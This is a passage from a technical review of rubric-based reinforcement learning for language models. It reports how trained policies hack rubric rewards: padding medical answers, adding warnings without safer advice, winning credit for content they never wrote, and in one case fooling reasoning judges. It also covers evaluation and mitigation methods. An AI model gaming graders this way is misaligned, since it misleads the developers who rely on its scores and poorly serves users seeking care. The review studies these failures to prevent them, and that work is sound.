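During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy's answers as slightly less safe. The policy had evidently learned to add warnings without giving safer advice.

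The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They followed the same prompts through eight checkpoints and compared each prompt only with itself, because answers to hard prompts tend to meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. As answers met more presence-based criteria, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong was unrelated to the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The answers had nearly tripled in length, and the policy probably made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

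The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, so they can't explain the ratings from judges who never saw them. A more likely reason is that the policy padded its HealthBench answers less, since they grew to only 1.7 times their original length.

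The judges' verdicts also depend on their instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical answers, but it is almost exactly how the two models differ. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions and then tried a different set. One of their policies, trained with an added penalty for breaking prompt-specific rules against padding and errors, won 20.7% of comparisons with the untrained model under the original instructions and 88.6% under the new ones. They did not report a win rate under the new instructions for the ordinary rubric reward. The decline in conciseness is hard to dispute, but whether the answers became worse overall depends partly on what the judge is told to value.

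### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

If the imbalance between presence-based and absence-based criteria causes the problem, changing their weights should help. Ryu and colleagues tested this on the same medical prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. A policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model. Increasing the weights of absence-based criteria raised the win rate to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria instead, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, raised it to 4.3%. Neither change shortened the answers much; they stayed above 8,000 characters, compared with about 2,400 for the untrained model. One answer, to a question about allergies and coughing, closed with "Stay well!" and then started again several times.

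A single yes-or-no criterion on padding is a weak deterrent, because an answer that already fails it loses nothing by getting longer. Ryu and colleagues therefore divided each answer into $n$ units of about a sentence and judged them separately. Let $N_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ contributes enough to meeting the rubric, and $C_i$ be 1 if it is factually correct. Their reward combines the resulting precision with coverage, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

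$$\text{Precision}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i,\qquad r=\frac{2\times\text{Precision}\times\text{Coverage}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Coverage}}$$

An answer with 36% coverage and 26% precision scores 0.30, while one with 33% coverage and 53% precision scores 0.41. The ordinary reward would rank the first answer higher. To discourage repetition, the grader divides one unit of credit for each criterion among all the sentences that address it.

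The policy trained this way won 68.0% of its comparisons on the medical prompts and 74.1% on HealthBench. Its coverage was 32.5%, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary reward. These wins are partly expected, because the new reward includes correctness and necessity, which the evaluator's instructions also emphasize. The safety rating is more informative because precision has no term for safety. It was 5.46 for the untrained model, 4.98 after ordinary rubric training and 6.06 with the new reward. Factual correctness only returned to about its original level, even though the new reward includes it.

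### Appropriateness on physicians' criteria

A judge has less freedom when applying written criteria than when giving an overall preference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses two sets of criteria from HealthBench to measure policies trained on medical rubrics from RubricHub. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which is the figure most papers report. Appropriateness is the score on the physician-consensus criteria, which are mostly about making the right decision for the user, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and it scored 0.62 on HealthBench's own test of agreement with physicians, close to the average physician's 0.65.

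Training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. One test conversation is just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which rules out a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

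The researchers tested several other explanations:

- **Length.** Halving the response limit shortened the answers by 42%, but appropriateness only reached 27.1.
- **The evaluator.** GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, also scored the trained policy far below the untrained model, at 14.4 against 33.7. Doubao-lite, from the training grader's own family, recorded a smaller fall, from 78.0 to 69.8.
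- **The training data.** Supervised training on answers that RubricHub's rubrics had selected raised appropriateness to 66.3.
- **Drift from the original model.** A strong penalty for drifting restored appropriateness to 49.3, but then the policy learned little and coverage reached only 28.4.
- **The weights.** Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates left appropriateness at 25.3.

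The check on length is less conclusive than it looks, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. The only reinforcement-learning policies that scored within seven points of the untrained model on appropriateness wrote fewer than 5,000 characters, and some of the physicians' criteria penalize wordiness directly. Still, length can't be the only cause of the lower scores, because policies that wrote between 10,000 and 12,000 characters had appropriateness scores ranging from about 26 to 37.

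The check on the evaluator also does not cover the training grader, which was Doubao-mini in every run. Before training, Doubao-lite gave credit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria. After training, this share was about 45%. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar rise in the share of undeserved credit with a weak grader. A stricter training grader might well have reduced the fall.

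The supervised result suggests that the criteria can pick out good answers from an ordinary set. They become less reliable when a policy searches for new ways to meet them.

### Easy criteria and hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, which has weight $w_i$. With positive weights, the expected reward and its rate of increase with $p_i$ are

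$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_ip_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A response earns the same fixed amount for meeting a criterion however hard that criterion is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can carry the same weight as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, but the model can easily produce the reminder, while the decision takes clinical reasoning it may not be capable of. A policy trained to maximize the reward will learn to meet the easy criteria first. In the bicarbonate example, the right dose and a wrong dose with good working tied for the same reason.

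The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit only for complete groups. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ (for a penalty, if it avoids the fault), and let $S_k$ be the set of criteria in group $k$. The group's verdict, its weight and the reward are

$$v_k=\prod_{i\in S_k}q_i,\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in S_k}|w_i|,\qquad r=\frac{\sum_k W_k\,v_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

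Suppose one group in the bicarbonate rubric contains the dose and the warning about overcorrection, with a total weight of 1.9, and the other contains the calculation and the interpretation, with a total weight of 1.0. The answer with the right dose and no working still scores 0.655, but the answer with the wrong dose drops to 0.345.

Grouping also shifts the incentive towards difficult criteria. If the policy meets criteria independently, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

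$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_m W_m}\prod_{j\in S_k,\,j\neq i}p_j$$

If a group has half the total weight and three criteria that the policy meets with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, improving on the hard criterion raises the expected reward at a rate of $0.5\times0.9\times0.9=0.405$, and improving on either easy one raises it at $0.5\times0.9\times0.2=0.09$. But a group in which every criterion is hard gives the policy almost no signal.

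A language model rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph, and the grader gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause naming an error that voids the whole group, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups, covering emergency recognition, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication.

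The researchers checked these incentives before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
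| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a policy can delete its key advice, name one extra item and still end up with a much higher score. Grouping removes the credit for bare names, and the failure clauses penalize the needless test. But even under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowers the score by only 2.2 points, perhaps because many of the untrained answers already failed the relevant group and couldn't lose more points there.

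### A partial recovery

After training, the choice of reward rule made a clear difference, averaged over three runs each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole rubric, one rating from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than the correlations, because the criteria's wording, the grader and the training algorithm all stayed the same.

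It is weaker evidence for ProRubric in particular. A grader that read the whole rubric and gave a single rating did just as well without any grouping, and this method also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. Giving partial credit within each group scored 36.3, so the strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to be essential. The improvement comes from no longer using the sum of separate criterion scores.

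No version came close to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a policy can raise its reward by adding material that completes another group, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. The researchers also added to every rubric a general criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness to 34.2 with the weighted sum and 43.1 with ProRubric, without lowering coverage. But that criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check, so the reward now covered appropriateness.

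### Results by domain

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing, but medicine was the worst case. Two models compared the trained policies' answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric. The next table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the policy trained on the weighted sum. The last two columns give the change in a broader appropriateness score, based on four general criteria: putting the main request first, adapting to the user's context, avoiding needless material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

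| Domain | Wins, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Wins, judged by GPT-5.6-luna | Appropriateness, weighted sum | Appropriateness, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34.3% | 6.4% | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 98.8% | 9.7% | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 75.7% | 55.1% | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 100% | 98.6% | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, both judges preferred the trained policy in almost every pair, and it also did better on the general criteria. On dialogue tasks, both judges preferred it again, but GPT-5.6-luna did so only slightly, and each judge rated more than a third of the pairs as ties.

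In science, the judges gave opposite verdicts on the same answers. Training made the answers more complete, raising the ResearchQA score from 51.8 to 62.9, but much less focused. Even on the answers it preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the trained policy avoided needless material at most 1% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model. It still preferred the trained policy's answers overall because they were more complete, while GPT-5.6-luna did not think the added completeness justified the length. A student writing a literature review might prefer the more complete answers, while someone with a quick question about the same topic might prefer the more focused ones.

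The researchers' explanation fits medicine better than the other domains. In medicine, naming an item earned 32% as much reward as adding unrequested substance. The share was 13% in dialogue and 7% in writing, and naming earned nothing in science. But appropriateness fell in science and rose in writing, so this share doesn't predict the direction of the change. Unrequested substance earned about as much reward in writing as in dialogue. The researchers don't explain the improvement in writing. They also note that the science rubrics have only 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the domain from that of the rubric.

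### Gains that reach beyond the training criteria

The clearest positive results come from instruction following. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. Experts wrote the prompts and the rubrics, with a median of 19 criteria per prompt. Typical tasks involve business documents and schedules with many interlocking requirements. The reward was the share of criteria met, as graded by GPT-5-mini.

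On new prompts from the same collection, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about level with an untrained Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The policy also improved on two benchmarks from other teams, where it passes a task only by meeting all of that task's requirements:

| Benchmark and skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| AdvancedIF, single request | 34.1% | 40.1% |
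| AdvancedIF, obeying standing instructions | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, remembering earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |
| MultiChallenge, staying consistent with itself | 33.5% | 44.0% |

Every training prompt was a single message, but the largest gain was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the training transferred because both settings require the same skill of keeping track of many requirements, whether they arrive together or one at a time. They did not test this explanation. The results also come from a single training run of a Qwen model, without a random-reward control.

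Careful work on the criteria may also have helped. For each criterion, the author wrote a version of the answer that should flip the grader's verdict and checked that it did. A criterion against alliteration in a poem initially failed because the grader flagged "his heart", so the author rewrote the criterion.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on 402 AdvancedIF prompts. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, eight of the nine instruction types improved or stayed level, and the largest gain was 4.5 points. A policy tends to learn the easier parts of a single rubric first, and on the training criteria this one improved most in style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

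Gains can also transfer across subjects. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), three Qwen models trained on rubrics for general chat all improved on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-4.1 graded their answers against physicians' criteria, so the gains did not depend on medical training prompts. But HealthBench scores mostly reflect coverage, and learning to write fuller answers in general would produce the same result. The medical policies whose appropriateness collapsed had also improved on HealthBench.

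Another way to test dependence on particular criteria is to keep changing which ones count during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random part of each rubric at every update, with the same selection for every response in a group. They trained on medical and scientific rubrics and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluate the policies on HealthBench Hard and ResearchQA. For Qwen3-8B after 600 updates, ignoring about half the criteria raised the share of context-awareness criteria met from 31.3% to 44.0% and the share of comparison criteria met from 41.9% to 55.9%. Communication scores barely changed. The results for a 4-billion-parameter model were mixed, and ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none.

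Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria cover almost the same quality and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups.

### When transfer occurs

Qualities that no criterion covers seem to improve when they depend on the skill that training rewards, and to decline when they conflict with meeting the criteria. For example, remembering an instruction from three messages ago takes a similar skill to remembering the twelfth requirement in a long prompt. Conciseness seems to decline because almost any criterion that checks whether something is present is easier to meet in a longer answer. Factual correctness is subject to both effects. Rubric training can improve a policy's knowledge or reasoning, as the gain on GPQA-Diamond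 suggests, but longer answers create more chances to be wrong.

How much of the user's request the rubric captures probably also matters. Someone who asks for a schedule with 19 constraints wants all 19, so a policy that meets more of them gives the user more of what they asked for, but a parent who mentions a baby's fever has not asked for 30 facts about fevers. Adding up separate criteria does little harm when the user wants every item, which could explain why it worked well for Mehta and colleagues and badly in medicine.

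A weakness of the comparison is that the two groups of studies measured different things. Mehta and colleagues inspected a sample of answers and saw no systematic decline in quality, but they did not report separate scores for conciseness or factual correctness. The medical studies did not test whether their policies got better at following instructions. A policy could easily gain in one respect and lose in the other, and nobody has yet tested the same policy for both.

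## Deciding how long to train

The same rubric reward can improve a policy for 200 updates and then make it worse over the next 400. The training reward often keeps rising in both phases, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. The decision is usually easier with verifiable rewards.

### How long verifiable rewards keep working

*JustRL* (2025) is a good comparison because its recipe is simple. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics in a single stage with fixed settings. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rises from 28% to 58% over 4,000 updates without collapsing or plateauing. With the same settings, a second model passes 70% in 3,000 updates.

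Such runs eventually level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the reward rises almost linearly for about 1,000 updates and then follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. In *BroRL* (2025), a model that had already trained for 3,000 updates gained only 0.4 points in mathematics when training continued unchanged, and then slipped back. Sampling more attempts per question restarted the improvement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) instead periodically resets the optimizer and the reference copy of the model. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) traces most plateaus to questions that are too easy or practically impossible, or to flaws in the checker or data that make a shortcut easier than reasoning.

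With a good checker, though, the training reward is a fair guide to progress. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), where a program checks proofs that code is correct, the reward and the success rate on held-out tasks moved together in every run. On one task, the success rate went from 3.1% to 68.8% and was still rising when the training budget ran out.

### When rubric runs peak

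Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method of ignoring random criteria, also tracked ordinary rubric runs in medicine and science. In the medicine run, both the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen3-8B on HealthBench Hard. Both scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The science run went worse. Its ResearchQA score peaked near update 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by update 600, when every answer reached the length limit.

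Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found a similar split with physician-written criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. A panel of three stronger models scored the policies on a separate test set, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. In both runs, the training reward rose while the panel's score fell.

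The policy received part of that reward for content it had not written. In one conversation, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The policy's answer contained only a remark that guidelines differ between regions, with no schedule, but the grader credited the criterion. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit".

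In a test of how far credit depends on content, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points more than removing generic statements. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some responses, but a policy rewarded this way has little reason to supply that content.

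The training reward can also fall, which is easier to notice. In the small *Autorubric* experiment on instruction following, the mean reward rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. Such a drop suggests unstable training more than reward hacking. The validation score peaked at 0.795 at update 25 of 50, up from 0.756 for the untrained model. The researchers kept the checkpoint from that update, but they chose it as the best of ten on the same 81 prompts they used to report its gain of 0.039. With fresh responses and a different judge, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant.

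In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), the rubric reward for a model that generates pictures of people trying on clothes also peaked early, near update 40, and then collapsed.

### Checking with a second judge

Yang and colleagues designed their measurements to detect reward hacking, but the same procedure works as a stopping rule:

1. Set aside prompts that do not occur in training, with rubrics from a different source.
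2. Every 20 updates, have the current policy answer them.
3. Grade each answer twice, once with the training grader and once with a stronger model from another company.
4. Save the checkpoint with the highest score from the stronger judge, and stop when that score has clearly turned down while the grader's keeps rising.

The size of the difference between the two judges' scores means little, since one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness only shifts the whole curve up or down, so it cannot explain why one curve falls while the other rises.

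A bias in the stronger judge that changes as the policy changes could explain its disagreement with the training grader, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The judge might, for example, grow harsher as answers get longer. The individual verdicts make this less likely to be the full explanation. At update 600, the training grader gave credit where the stronger judge did not on 41.5% of the medical criteria, and the reverse happened on only 2.5%. The late answers also consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, as one would expect from a policy exploiting a lenient grader.

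Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it is too expensive for grading every training response but affordable for grading a fixed test set every 20 updates.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. It relies on a model scoring far higher on a rubric when it can read that rubric. With the medical criteria in its instructions, untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.75 with their panel, higher than the policy trained with the weak grader ever scored without them. Much of the task of training is therefore to get the policy to write without the rubric the way it already writes with it.

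Their measure, the self-internalization gap, tracks how close the policy has come:

1. At a given checkpoint, put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample 10 responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same response.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, and take the mean over all responses.

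In symbols,

$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}\big(o^{(t)}_{i,j}\big)-\ell^{\text{cond}}\big(o^{(t)}_{i,j}\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $K=10$, $o^{(t)}_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th response to prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ are the averages with and without the rubric. The gap is normally negative and closes towards zero as the policy learns.

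Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about $e^{-0.3}=0.74$ times as likely without the rubric. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, the ratio rises to 0.90. When the gap stops narrowing, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric rewards.

Mahmoud and colleagues computed the gap throughout their four runs with weak and strong graders. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, but any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is stronger evidence, since in every run the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. The training reward, by contrast, peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, including those that had been getting worse for some time.

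On HealthBench, the weakly graded medical policy peaked at update 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the strongly graded one kept improving until update 350. The choice of checkpoint mattered less for panel reward. For weakly graded policies of three sizes, checkpoints chosen by the gap earned at most 0.13% less reward than the best checkpoint, while those chosen by training reward earned 0.45% to 1.81% less.

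Longer answers don't seem to explain the signal. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one. If the gap closed because answers got longer, it should have closed further with the weak grader, but it stalled there.

More seriously, the gap cannot show whether the rubric is worth following. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges who saw no rubric mostly preferred the untrained model to the final medical policy. A second judge that applies rubrics has the same weakness. A developer relying on either signal would have continued the run, so developers also need some comparisons by people or models that have not seen any criteria.

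A cruder warning sign is a jump in the share of rewards at 0 or above 0.99. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where each round of training produces the rubric writer for the next, this jump came one round before performance collapsed. The paper recommends stopping after two or three rounds.

### Changes that prolong improvement

A developer can also try to move the peak, or at least reduce the decline after it. The effects below come from different tests, so they are comparable only within each row.

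| Change to the training | Measure | Ordinary rubric reward | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring about half the criteria at random | HealthBench Hard, average over updates 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Ignoring about half the criteria at random | ResearchQA, average over updates 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Rewarding precision as well as coverage | Wins over the untrained model, medical prompts | 3.1% | 68.0% |
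| Rewarding precision as well as coverage | Wins over the untrained model, ResearchQA | 16.1% | 67.1% |
| Adding new criteria at every update | Wins over the untrained model, medical prompts | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| Revising and reweighting criteria, with evidence checks | PubMedQA, biomedical questions with an answer key | 70.0 | 76.8 |

Ignoring random criteria slows the decline but hardly raises the peak. The best medical score was 31.5 with the change and 31.2 without it, and the best science scores were 69.8 and 67.5. A developer who saves the best checkpoint of an ordinary medical run therefore gets a better model than one who ignores half the criteria and trains to the end. The medical effect may not be real. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice with half the medical criteria ignored, and its average scores late in training were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2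 for the ordinary reward. The science effect for the 8-billion-parameter model is larger than the difference between those two runs. In both domains the advantage lasted through two passes over the data, or about 900 updates.

Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. This lowered the late medical average to 27.0, below the average with the ordinary reward, even though only those criteria affect a GRPO update. They suspect that the extra weight concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

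Rewarding precision has a much larger effect, probably because it changes what the policy gains from a longer answer. In the experiments by Ryu and colleagues, coverage under the ordinary reward levelled off early, while precision and the win rate against the untrained model kept falling. With precision in the reward, both rose gradually throughout training. The two goals need not conflict much either. The general form of their reward is

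$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{Precision}\times\text{Coverage}}{\beta^2\times\text{Precision}+\text{Coverage}}$$

where a $\beta$ above 1 favours coverage. At $\beta=1.25$ the policy reached a coverage of 35.8%, level with the ordinary reward's 35.7%, and a precision of 49.0% instead of 25.5%. Three passes over the medical prompts come to only about 290 updates, however, so the result says little about whether the improvement would last for thousands.

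### Rewriting the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target, so several groups change the criteria as the policy changes. Online Rubrics Elicitation (Rezaei et al., 2025) has a language model compare the current policy's responses with those of a control policy at every update and derive new criteria from the differences. These criteria can in principle penalize undesirable behavior soon after it appears. When Ryu and colleagues tested the method with the untrained model as the control, it produced the highest coverage of any reward they tried, 38.7%. But the answers were still about 8,700 characters long, and the policy lost nearly nine in ten comparisons with the untrained model. The new criteria seem to have mostly rewarded even more coverage.

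Fan and Yoon revise existing criteria instead. Their method, MetaRubric, works in stages. During each stage, the grader scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts, so a response that never asks where the patient lives should get no credit on a criterion that requires the question. Between stages, the program moves weight towards the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. A language model also rewords ambiguous criteria, but the program keeps a revision only if it brings the grader's verdicts closer to reference verdicts on held-out cases. By the end of training, 45% of the HealthBench criteria had changed.

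The gain on PubMedQA is welcome because a program can check the answers, but it is less clear that MetaRubric's changes to the reward caused it. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 76.4 without those changes, two questions out of 500 behind MetaRubric.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the timing of the revisions matters. Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the final HealthBench rubrics, without revising them further. It scored 9.04 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model, 10.56 for training with the ordinary reward and the original criteria, and 13.02 for the full method. Criteria that suit a policy late in training may be a poor starting point for an untrained one. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the comparisons are between finished policies, so they do not show whether MetaRubric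 postpones the peak.

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first tested a fixed schedule in which one Qwen3-8B model alternates between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics. Between updates 500 and 1,000, the model's average score on five tests with answer keys rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. Tied rewards probably contributed. The share of response groups that gave no training signal because every response received the same reward rose from 29% at update 800 to 44% at update 1,000.

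Their own method switches roles only when needed. If too many groups get uniformly high scores, training moves to the rubric writer, which is rewarded for criteria that separate responses the old rubric scored almost the same. When the rubrics stop improving, training returns to the answers. This method beat the fixed schedule on all eight of the researchers' tests. But the reward for new rubrics treats the old rubric's ranking of each pair as correct and penalizes any reversal. If the old bicarbonate rubric scored an answer with the wrong dose slightly higher, the rubric writer would learn to write criteria that favor that answer more strongly.

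### Staying power

*JustRL* kept improving for 4,000 updates, and none of these rubric runs has matched that. The ordinary medical and scientific runs peaked at around 200 to 250 updates with a weak grader and kept improving until about 350 with a strong one. The closest is the fiction curriculum, which adds a criterion every 100 updates and ran for 1,300. Policies trained with reasoning judges appeared to improve for almost as long, but inspection of one showed that it had learned to fool its judges.

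Update counts are only roughly comparable, because the amount of learning per update varies. Mahmoud and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high as Yang and colleagues. Few groups have tried rubric rewards for thousands of updates, partly because every response needs a call to a grader, so a recipe that keeps improving for longer may well exist. But the shortage of long runs cannot explain the early peaks. The weakly graded runs had hundreds of updates left when their quality began to fall, and some of the best verifiable-reward runs were still improving when the training budget ended.

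## Scoring the trained model without circular evaluation

Any claim about a finished policy needs a trustworthy score, and in this field the score usually comes from a rubric, just as the reward does. If the test and the reward have too much in common, a high final score may only confirm that training raised its own reward. This is circular evaluation, and four kinds of overlap can cause it:

- The grader is also the evaluator, so any phrasing that won undeserved credit in training wins it again in the test.
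- One author writes both the training rubrics and the test criteria. The policy has then practised that author's idea of a good response, including whatever the author tends to forget.
- The training and test prompts come from one pool, so the test can't show how the policy handles other people's questions.
- The evaluator is a different model but has the same biases as the grader.

Biases shared by the training grader and the evaluation judge are the hardest to notice, because the evaluation looks independent when a paper names a different model for each. For example, a Llama policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts without doing what users asked, even though it had never trained against that benchmark's judge.

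### The overlaps in Rubrics as Rewards

In the main medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini both graded responses during training and evaluated the trained model. The criteria and questions overlapped less between training and testing, since the test criteria came from physicians and the training questions came from other datasets. The follow-up experiment used HealthBench for both training and testing, which Gunjal and colleagues say amplifies the gains. For the policy trained on physicians' rubrics, the same group of physicians also wrote the training and test criteria.

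Using the same model to judge both training and evaluation inflates absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons. The policy trained on direct ratings also had gpt-4o-mini as its judge, so it had the same chance to learn what that model overrates. But it learned to earn a high general rating, while the rubric-trained policies learned to score well when gpt-4o-mini was given criteria, which is much closer to the test. Some of their 31% advantage could come from this similarity.

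The medical run that Yang and colleagues tracked with two judges gives a rough idea of how large the inflation can get. The gap between the scores from gpt-4o-mini (the training grader) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 29 to 44 points. A study that evaluated only with gpt-4o-mini would have counted those 15 points as progress. The inflation also varied with policy size. Late in training, the share of criteria that gpt-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected was 40% for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 58% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. A shared grader can therefore distort comparisons between policies too.

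Researchers can create this overlap without meaning to. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code hosted by the UK government, includes a version of *HealthBench* whose default judge is gpt-4o-mini. Because gpt-4o-mini is popular and cheap, researchers may also use it as the grader in training. If they then run the benchmark with default settings, the same model grades both training and evaluation.

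### How far published results are from the reward

The least circular evaluations are tests that a program can mark, judgments by human experts, and measurements of a model's effects on its users. The largest expert comparison in medicine comes from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from these physicians and several models, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses above those of the physicians and older models.

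The table is ordered roughly from the evidence that overlaps most with training to the most independent evidence. The last column compares the rubric-trained policy with the starting model unless it names another comparison.

| Result | Evaluator | Criteria or test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and colleagues, new questions | the training grader | same rubric writer | better |
| Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench | the training grader | physicians' criteria | better than direct rating |
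| Ye and colleagues, HealthBench Hard | GPT-4.1 | same benchmark as training | better |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong grader | three frontier models | the training rubrics | better |
| Yang and colleagues, HealthBench Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | physicians' criteria, new prompts | peaks, then declines |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong grader | the same three models | no rubric | worse |
| Huang and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | a program | answer key | slightly better |
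| Motwani and colleagues, fiction | three annotators | blind comparison | better |
| OpenAI, health answers | physicians | blind status not stated, general qualities | better than older models, rubric effect not isolated |
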